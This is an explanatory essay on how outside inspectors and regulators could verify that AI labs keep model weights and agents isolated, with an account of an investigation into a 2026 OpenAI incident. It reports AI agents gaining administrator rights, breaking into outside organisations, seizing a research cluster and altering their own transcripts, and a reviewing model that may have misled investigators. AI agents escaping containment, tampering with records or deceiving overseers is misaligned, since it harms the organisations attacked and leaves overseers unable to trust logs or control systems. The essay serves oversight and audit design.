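| Cameras | Record who opens which rack | Copying by someone who logs in from elsewhere |
| Short-notice visits | Compare the cables with the plan, and test a sandbox that is already running | A copy that left before the visit |

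Seals and cameras work well for checking hardware. If an inspector seals every unused port on a server and finds the seals intact a month later, probably nobody has plugged a drive into those ports. Intact seals are better evidence than a policy that bans drives, and they cover the whole month instead of only the day of an inspection. Seals can be inexpensive. Harack and colleagues mention glue mixed with glitter, which sets in a random pattern that an inspector can photograph and compare later.

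The comparison with nuclear material fails for model weights because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. Stealing plutonium leaves less of it behind, so careful weighing can reveal the theft. After a theft of weights, an inspector could count every drive and find every file in place without learning whether copies exist elsewhere. Harack and colleagues describe it as "extremely difficult" to show credibly that nobody has copied a set of data.

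A gap in the record does more damage at an AI lab than at a uranium store. If a camera at the store fails for a night, inspectors can open the containers and measure again, but no later measurement can show that nobody copied a model's weights while a camera was down. The IAEA had a similar problem after Iran removed its cameras in June 2022. Inspectors lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was producing, and the agency later said that it could not restore that knowledge.

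Nuclear inspectors can also tolerate small errors. The IAEA uses eight kilograms of plutonium as a rough measure of the amount needed for a bomb, so a discrepancy of a few grams is not an emergency. But a single complete copy of a model's weights is a total loss. Even for uranium, accounting covers only the sites that inspectors know about, and Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. A thief would likewise keep a stolen model on a machine that the lab does not control and the inspector does not know about.

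An inspector may at least be able to show that a particular machine no longer holds a copy. Cankaya describes filling all of the machine's memory and disks with random data, then asking for pieces of it back. If the machine returns them correctly and quickly, without help from another computer, it has no room left for anything else. Filling the working memory of a group of AI servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks hours. Experiments are at an early stage. The method could be useful when a server leaves the secure area for repair or resale, but the inspector must have the machine to test it.

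## What access inspectors get and whether the records can be trusted

Inspectors can check only the machines, records and people that a lab lets them reach. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers into its offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and they published their findings and the terms they worked under. OpenAI set the period they could study, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from their report. They investigated the agents' behaviour rather than the sandbox, but anyone inspecting a sandbox would have to negotiate the same terms.

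### Six days at OpenAI

Two of the researchers worked for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and spent six days on site over three visits. The agreement listed seven questions, such as which models took part and how they reasoned. METR had proposed similar versions of six of them in an earlier post, and OpenAI added the other one.

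OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June through 13 July. It said that an agent first gained administrator rights over the package service on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The researchers' terms did not allow them to check the June date. Nearly all the transcripts they read, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning, came from 7 July or later. The investigation excluded May, when agents first reached the internet, and the week after 13 July, when agents took control of a research cluster.

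The agreement also excluded three questions an isolation inspector would want to ask: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether the planned repairs would be effective. The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did during one week in July, but almost no evidence of whether OpenAI's sandboxes are isolated today.

The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked staff for data and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They also could not run the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

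### How the researchers discovered missing data

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The researchers started with about 80 transcripts, received about 200 more, and got the full record of the agents' message board late on the last day. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they were unsure how complete the data were. They proposed a broader set of data but offered to continue without it. OpenAI chose to continue because collecting the rest would take substantial time.

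On the second visit, the researchers tested the data. They picked 100 messages from the board at random, found 15 about the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then invited the researchers back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search, for a total of about 1,300 after removing duplicates. This time they could link 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set, although for six of those they could not find the action that wrote the message.

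If the investigation had ended after two days, the report would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was hiding the rest. It had selected the early transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, which is a reasonable way to find important events but is likely to miss some of them.

An isolation inspector could use the same test by taking connections at random from a network tap and asking the lab which job made each one, or by taking jobs from the cloud bill and asking for their logs. If the lab can't match one item in a sample of 100, that suggests less than about 5 per cent of the total is missing. The two records need to come from separate sources, though. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the test could not reveal activity missing from both.

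Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. The model made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. METR could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. An inspector could reduce this risk by using another developer's model, ideally one that runs on the lab's premises so that the transcripts stay there.

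### Records that agents can reach

Agents had altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated. The alterations the researchers found were small and obvious, but the researchers could not rule out more thorough ones. They had a similar doubt about the message board, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster that ran the package service. Still, they thought it unlikely that agents had materially changed the messages.

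Anyone who breaks through a boundary may also gain control of the records kept inside it, so those records are least reliable after a breach, when an inspector most needs them. A lab therefore needs to keep an independent copy outside the boundary, in a store that accepts new entries but does not let the agents or the cluster's administrators change old ones.

An outside auditor could hold fingerprints of the logs, as in the designs for recording network traffic, while the lab keeps the logs themselves. One 32-byte fingerprint per minute is less than 17 megabytes a year. At that rate, smuggling out a terabyte of weights in place of fingerprints would take about 60,000 years. A full copy of the logs is more useful after an incident, but it needs a much larger outbound connection, which the lab must then treat as another way weights could leave.

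An outside copy of the records also preserves any entries that were false when they were written. The lab should therefore make its records on equipment that the agents cannot reach, and compare them with a second record from a separate device. For example, a network tap records traffic to an outside address even if the agent's transcript omits it.

Keeping copies of records outside the lab would also protect against careless staff. If an auditor had held a dated copy of the NSA's lost spreadsheet of privileged users, the agency could have quickly checked its claim that it had reduced their number.

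### METR's defence and its critics

METR called the exercise an "excellent precedent", stressing that OpenAI had brought in outsiders during its own investigation, answered their questions and shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had earlier argued that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

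METR also secured the right to describe the scope and general terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions. Readers therefore have the researchers' word that no important finding was redacted without notice.

In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a LessWrong forum post about the report, one reader called the team "way too small" and asked why nobody outside OpenAI was investigating how agents had gained control of its cluster. Another argued against calling the report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite METR next time. This critic praised the researchers but blamed OpenAI's terms, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board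 gets after a plane crash. Others replied that OpenAI had twice invited the team back, and that a limited outside report was much better than having only the company's own.

METR conceded part of the criticism. It wrote that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that it knew a report might discourage them from inviting outsiders again. These concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although it stood by its conclusions. But the researchers did press OpenAI about the missing data, and got most of it. The critics' objection to the scope is harder to answer, because even investigators with no fear of offending a company cannot report on questions they have agreed not to study.

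### Who sets the scope

Labs and outside evaluators have negotiated different terms for access. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of a model that OpenAI was about to release for anyone to download. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published review. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements for four groups, including METR, to work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of these arrangements.

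| Work at OpenAI | Scope | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | Deliberately narrow, under guidelines from OpenAI | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| METR and Redwood Research, July–August 2026 | Seven questions about a period that OpenAI chose; six days on site | OpenAI could redact non-public information, but not the general terms |
| Apollo Research, from November 2026 | Whether models try to undermine human control; six people for four months | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
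| Transluce, from November 2026 | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | Transluce can publish an assessment and has announced its working conditions |

The right to publish has become stronger, but the evaluators' access remains in dispute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's voluntary action, but concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's pledge.

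Within three weeks, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained in writing that OpenAI was treating "one part of one model's training" as the full scope of the assessment, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers are concerned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

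OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, but an isolation audit could lead to the same dispute. "Access to the cluster" could mean one machine, its firewall rules or every cable in the building. The agreement should list the machines, exits, records and dates that the inspector may examine, so that both sides can tell whether the lab has kept its promise. It should also let the inspector report requests that the lab refused. METR's account of its data requests was useful because it showed readers how incomplete the early transcripts were.

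OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes open-ended testing in which some outside teams use their own methods. This freedom helps less if the company chooses the question they investigate. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors also define their own criteria and adjust the scope when new issues emerge.

Apollo agreed not to publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes. Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. This restriction would matter a great deal in an isolation audit. If an engineer mentioned a temporary connection that was missing from the network plan, the inspector would have to find the connection or get the lab to confirm it before publishing, and the lab might close it in the meantime.

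### Who pays the inspector

An auditor who depends on a lab's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting it. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepted credits for OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. With the credits, the team could do analysis that it could not have done by hand in six days. They also made the investigators dependent on OpenAI for their main research tool and for how fast they could use it.

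Other outside experts have different ties to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company brought in advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings and help improve its procedures. An adviser that helps design a boundary may be well qualified to inspect it, but would be checking some of its own work. Goodfire, another of the four groups in OpenAI's November programme, turned down an offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, according to a news report that Mowshowitz cites. He took the refusal as a good sign about Goodfire's motives, though he thought its role looked much like contract work.

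Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose all financial relationships, that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between labs and audit firms. They also call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. For example, several labs could pay into a common fund, and someone other than the labs could choose the auditor.

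METR's experience suggests that changing who pays auditors would solve only part of the problem. METR took no fee but still worried about not being invited back. As long as access is voluntary, a lab can pressure an unpaid auditor by refusing to let it in, and only a legal right of access would remove that power.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor can make these limits clear by giving each conclusion an assurance level. Brundage and colleagues propose four, which they call AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors assume less, rely less on what the company tells them, and examine the whole organisation rather than mainly one system.

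The table applies the levels to the claim "the weights cannot leave this cluster". The checks in the last column are illustrations.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What checking the claim might involve |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | That the information the company provides is largely accurate and complete | Read the network plan and firewall rules that the lab supplies, and watch a connection test |
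| AAL-2 | Less of what the company states, because the auditor sees more non-public information | Choose which records to see and whom to interview; look for other copies in backups and at partners |
| AAL-3 | Few assumptions about the company's systems and procedures | Measure all outbound traffic with the auditor's own equipment, seal unused ports and keep records outside the lab |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that would let the company hide a material fact | Show that there is no secret exit, machine or copy, even if managers and engineers are working together to hide one |

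At AAL-1, the auditor could conclude that the exits the lab had listed were closed during the test. That would be useful if the lab was honest but careless, as in most of the 2026 cases, but not if it had deliberately left a cable off the plan.

Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out deception serious enough to change the audit's conclusion. At any lower level, the auditor takes some of the company's claims on trust, and a dishonest company needs to falsify only those. For example, an AAL-3 auditor might accurately measure every cable from the cluster but fail to discover that the lab had copied the weights to a second cluster beforehand.

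Brundage and colleagues considered the two highest levels technically and organisationally infeasible in January 2026. At these levels, an audit of the claim about weights would need traffic-recording devices, some of which exist only as designs. Nobody knows how to reliably exclude a hidden transmitter or prove that no one has copied a file. The industry would also need many more qualified auditors, and someone to check the quality of their work. Brundage and colleagues want research and early trials to make these levels achievable and affordable.

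In the meantime, they recommend that frontier AI in general start at AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, and that the leading companies aim for AAL-2 in the near term. The Hugging Face investigation was probably close to AAL-1, since OpenAI supplied the records and defined the questions, although the researchers' test for missing data meant they had to take less on trust.

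### The auditor as a way in

Every inspection gives more people access to a lab's secrets. An isolation inspector may never need to open the weights, but does need to know where they are, which machines connect to them and which defences failed the tests. A report containing those details would be very useful to a thief. If a lab shared it with five outside firms, and each had a 2 per cent chance of a serious breach in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one breach that year would be nearly 10 per cent.

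METR had two security incidents of its own in 2026. In March, thieves stole an access key for public AI models from a researcher's personal cloud machine, which a faulty login system had left open to the internet for several days. METR (2026) disclosed that the thieves used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of credits. Staff did not notice sooner because heavy use was normal for their work and the developer had donated the credits, so there was no bill.

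In May, somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it, perhaps to get access to frontier models. METR took a service offline after the warning, then restored it a few days later without noticing a flaw that exposed a database of unpublished results. The database also contained some sensitive model outputs that somebody had put there by mistake. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The hackers had probed the same service, but METR saw no sign that they had found the flaw or taken anything.

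METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information to the attackers. It has since hired a head of security and separated its public services from its internal systems. It already held a SOC 2 Type I report, so labs and auditors both have reason to look beyond each other's certificates. METR works with several AI companies, and in August Anthropic said it was planning an independent METR review of incidents at Anthropic. A serious breach at METR could therefore affect more than one lab.

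Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, set out these risks systematically. They ran a taskforce for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google, and drew on 39 experts. They identified seven security risks that come with outside access:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
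- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safety measures
- accidental exposure of data
- compromised credentials
- access that continues after the work has ended

METR's March incident involved compromised credentials, and its May incident involved accidental exposure. The taskforce rated how serious each risk is for six types of access, from sending a model questions to reaching the computers it runs on. It then proposed technical, procedural and contractual safeguards and said whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible for each. A lab can use the ratings to match its precautions to the access an evaluator needs, instead of refusing all deep access because some of it is dangerous.

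Hurel and colleagues wrote about people who evaluate models and did not cover government regulators, but several of their principles also suit inspectors checking isolation, such as giving people only the access they need and ending it on a fixed date. An inspector could watch while staff run commands, or use an account that can read settings but not change them.

Measures that protect the lab can also weaken the inspection. If the inspector's notes have to stay on the lab's computers, the lab controls the inspector's evidence. The METR team began its report on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI sent the team the draft the next morning. An inspector could detect later changes by taking away a digital fingerprint of the notes. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, or having an AI summarise it. The AI's summaries would need careful checking,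 because METR's AI analysts made errors.

### How long a finding lasts

The METR and Redwood report appeared on 26 August, and another OpenAI model reached the internet 25 days later. The report covered a different system and period, so the incident did not contradict it. But the incident showed that the report could not be taken as evidence that OpenAI's sandboxes were secure in general.

Inspectors can limit such misunderstandings by including dates in the claim. "The weights could not leave this cluster on 1 August" remains true after the lab changes its firewall on 2 August, but "the weights cannot leave this cluster" may not. A customer who relies on the second claim needs regular inspections. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an assessment of whole companies that METR designed to repeat periodically rather than with each new model. A similar timetable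 would suit isolation audits, because engineers change networks between model releases too.

If a lab claims that the weights did not leave in July, later changes to the network cannot make the claim false, but proving it requires complete and trustworthy records from that month. If the lab kept those records only inside the cluster, an inspector who arrives in October has no outside copy from July to compare them with and cannot create one. The inspector has to trust the lab's records or leave the claim unconfirmed.

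## Who has the legal power to demand the evidence

Auditors such as METR can examine a lab only if it invites them, but as of December 2026 the European Commission can compel answers from developers of the most capable AI models. California can punish some false statements but sends no inspectors, and the US federal government relies mostly on labs' promises.

### What the European Commission can demand

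The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". They must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. A claim that model weights are isolated falls under the cybersecurity duty.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the answers are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. For this, it can require access through the model's interface or by other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93, it can order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

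A company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies if it refuses access or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. A false claim in a blog post is not such an answer, so an official who wants to hold a lab to its published isolation claim should formally ask the lab to repeat it in writing.

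These powers are better suited to inspecting a model than a network. A lab could argue that Article 92 lets the Commission's experts evaluate a model but not test the firewall around it. The articles on general-purpose models also contain no express right to enter a building, although the EU's Digital Services Act gives the Commission that right for very large online platforms. Even an express right would be hard to use on a cluster in the United States, because EU officials would need permission to enter.

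A voluntary Code of Practice sets out in more detail how developers can meet their duties. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and Meta refused, though the Act still binds Meta. Signatories define which attackers their security should stop, including insiders. For unreleased weights, the Code calls for encryption, tight limits on access, sandboxes that make it harder for a model to copy itself out, and a register of every device and location that holds the weights. An inspector could check that register against the equipment in the building.

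The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test models for systemic risk. A developer may skip this if it searched early and found nobody qualified, or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. These evaluators study what a model can do, so even a thorough report might contain no evidence about the network.

Signatories should report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days of learning about it, so the deadline doesn't apply to a theft nobody has noticed.

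### The information requests and the expected proceedings

In October the Commission used its power to ask about isolation directly. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On security, the Commission asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

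Virkkunen named no companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into outside organisations during the summer. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Constantin. An auditor in that position could only have asked again or reported the refusal, whereas the AI Office could issue a request backed by fines.

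Formal proceedings may follow in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law.

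About 12 weeks passed between OpenAI's disclosure in July and the first public reports of the requests. In that time OpenAI rebuilt its sandboxes and another of its models got out. A regulator that takes this long cannot test the boundary that failed, because it no longer exists. The regulator has to rely on records, so it should use its first request to tell the company to preserve them.

### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

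Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market. According to Stanciuc, lawyers who doubt the Commission's case point out that both companies' incidents happened during tests. If these lawyers are right, the exemption covers the environments that failed in 2026, and the Commission could have trouble forcing a developer to provide evidence about a sandbox used only for unreleased models.

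The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The text gives some support for a broad reading. Article 2 does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the agents acted on real companies. Signatories to the Code also promised to manage risk throughout a model's life, which begins before its release.

Neither point settles the question. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well. The Code is voluntary, so a promise in it cannot make the law cover an activity that the law exempts.

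The exemption looks strongest for the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and weaker for any model already on sale at the time of the test. The Commission can also ask a company what it learned from an escape when it assessed the risks of the next model it released. The answer would provide indirect evidence about the sandbox, through an inquiry into a product the Act plainly covers.

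The dispute matters less for claims about weights. A company that sells access to a model has to protect that model's weights, whatever other research it does on the same cluster.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The framework must also cover the risks of using models internally, including that a model gets around the company's oversight.

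A lab meets the duty to publish by describing its practices, and it may redact details to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. It must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. Readers can compare the framework with later incidents, but they cannot check the firewall. The law requires companies to follow their published frameworks, so the state can enforce a specific promise, such as a check before every evaluation, but has little to enforce if the promise is vague.

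Developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public does not see these summaries. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, which could matter for isolation because an engineer may know about an undocumented connection.

California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including for a materially false statement about how a company follows its framework. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time is exempt, which would probably protect a lab that made an honest mistake like Anthropic's about the machines at Irregular. EU law allows fines for negligence, so the same mistake could carry more legal risk there. For a company with $20 billion in yearly sales, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum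 for a single violation.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a thief copied the weights and simply kept them, that provision would not require a report. Signatories to the EU's Code would have five days to report the same theft.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US research institute, examined California's SB 53 in November. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law's design as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose evidence while government bodies verify their claims. On isolation, SB 53 relies mostly on trust, because it gives nobody a right to enter, connect to or measure a lab's systems. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and better information on serious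 incidents. They call the law a first step that should generate evidence for later rules, and note that it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

### Proposals in Congress

There is no equivalent federal law. In a statement quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, Representative Lori Trahan said that no independent auditors verify the companies' safety claims and that no federal agency has clear authority to step in. The executive order, issued in June 2026, did not change this. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points to a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval of models before release, but argues that the order's government benchmark could support a mandatory system later. According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the White House and the largest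 developers agreed in August on a voluntary framework whose rulebook the government is keeping private.

The Federal Trade Commission can already demand documents and testimony if it suspects that a company has deceived its customers, and police can ask a judge for a search warrant if they suspect a crime. Both powers require suspicion, so they are of little use for routine checks. A senator's letter, like the one Blunt Rochester sent to Meta, is only a request unless a committee follows it with a subpoena.

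Three proposals in Congress would go further, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in Transformer, an AI policy publication. Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would all set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Under Schiff's bill, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. That would be too late to check isolation, because agents escaped and weights were worth stealing long before release.

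The SAFE AI Act would address that problem by placing government evaluators inside the companies. An evaluator who works there every day could watch a sandbox change, or hear about a temporary connection and ask to see it the same day. But working in the office would not automatically give evaluators access to the firewall rules or to a data centre in another state, so the final text would have to grant both. It would also have to cover outside testing companies such as Irregular. Even if Congress passed the draft, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

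### Auditors by 31 December

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page accord on 29 September. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor models for dangerous abilities and for unintended access to technical systems.
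2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees repairs.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies "have to self-police", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law.

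On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, which the White House published that evening. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement that the companies will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December. By then they will also form an internal team and announce plans for their controls. Minimum standards for the controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to convene its board committee by the same date.

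None of these commitments specifies what the auditor may inspect. The controls should stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways", so an auditor would have good grounds to ask about sandboxes. The contract that each lab signs determines whether the auditor can also test connections, inspect the package service or visit an outside testing company. The published commitments do not mention the theft of weights. Amazon and Microsoft, whose cloud platforms offer Anthropic's Claude, have not signed them.

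Press accounts differ about what the auditor should assess. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that auditors will check whether AI systems work as their designers intended, while Rugaber and colleagues report that they will check whether the controls work. An auditor could check whether a model works as intended by testing it through its public interface, without seeing any part of the network.

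The findings go to the board committee. The accord does not require anyone to share them with the government or the public, so outsiders may learn that an audit took place but not that it found an open connection. A board can order repairs faster than a regulator can, and it has reason to want the truth if a breach would damage the company, but it also has reason to keep a bad result quiet. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline.

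Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. That criticism is fair for isolation, where a company can determine the result by choosing which machines are inspected. The accord is still progress from a year earlier, because six companies have publicly promised to hire an auditor.

### The same four questions for each regime

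| Regime | May inspectors enter the site? | May they test systems? | May they see the infrastructure that holds weights? | What follows from a false claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No express right in the articles on general-purpose models | Yes for the model; open to dispute for the sandbox and network | The Commission can demand documents about it, but has no express right to examine the machines | A fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, if the claim was in an answer to a formal request |
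| California's SB 53 | No | No | No; the lab publishes a description and may redact it | A penalty of up to $1 million, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Yes, government evaluators would work inside companies | Yes for models; the network would depend on the final text | It would depend on the final text | Nothing yet; the draft would make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others |
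| White House accord | Only if the lab's contract with its auditor allows it | Only if the contract allows it | Only if the contract allows it | No penalty under the accord |

The EU has the strongest penalties in force, but its clearest powers are over documents and models. If a lab agreed, the accord's auditors could get much deeper access than the European Commission, but the lab could also withdraw that access.

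### Secrets that labs want to keep

Labs have even more reason to fear exposing their defences to a regulator than to a private auditor, because a regulator might hold the network plans of every large developer. The regulator could reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive documents at the lab and taking away only cryptographic fingerprints of them.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators desks, badges and access to the company's training and safety procedures. According to Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, the evaluators could publish key findings about risks and incidents, and about any access they did not receive, without editorial control by Anthropic. The company kept the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact findings just because they were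 unfavourable.

Critics told Krywko that this right was too broad (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thought the argument on safety was already lost once the right was reserved in a first proposal. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expected redaction decisions to be political and commercial.

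Most of what an auditor finds when checking isolation is security-sensitive. Publishing the address of an open connection before the lab closes it would help attackers, so the lab needs some right to redact the auditor's report. But the lab could use the same right to hide that a connection was open. A fair rule would let the lab withhold the location and method, and let the auditor publish that the claim was false, when the fault began and whether anyone has fixed it. A regulator could receive the full report.

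Chiodo and Edwards also worry that evaluators who share an office with a lab's staff will become too friendly to criticise them. The same risk would apply to the government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act. Rotating them between companies would help, though they would bring knowledge of one lab's secrets to the next.

### Too few auditors, and too slow

Krywko reports that six companies have promised to hire auditors within four weeks, but that no standard defines a rigorous audit of a frontier AI company. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role they do not understand. He also thinks access to people matters more than documents, since a million files are as useless to an auditor as none. To check isolation, the team would need network engineers, cloud software specialists and people who understand AI agents.

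Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI took six people four months, or 24 person-months. If an isolation audit took as much work, auditing each of the six signatories once would take 144 person-months, not counting cloud providers or testing companies. A team of 24 could finish in six months, but the first networks it checked would have changed by then.

Audit firms see both an opportunity and a danger in the shortage. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called the problem of who audits the auditors a giant loophole in the accord. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that rules would protect firms that do the work properly from being undercut by those that don't. Both writers work in auditing and could gain from rules that favour established firms. Their concern is still sound, because a lab that must hire an auditor by 31 December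 can choose the one that asks for the least access.

Slow regulators can lose their powers in practice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework that would make developers submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government evaluator, before release. The evaluator could not block a release, and developers could release their models anyway if the evaluator missed its deadline. A lab would therefore gain from any delay, including one it caused by answering the evaluator slowly.

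The accord's own timetable, by contrast, gives an auditor too little time. An auditor hired on 31 December would have one month before the target date for the first board meeting. METR and Redwood Research needed about that long to study mainly one week of agents' behaviour. In January an auditor could watch connection tests, read firewall rules and follow the permitted services at a few sandboxes. That would be enough to catch a fault like Irregular's if the affected machines were on the list, but the auditor could not show that controls had worked over a period, because the minimum standards for those controls are not due until the end of January.
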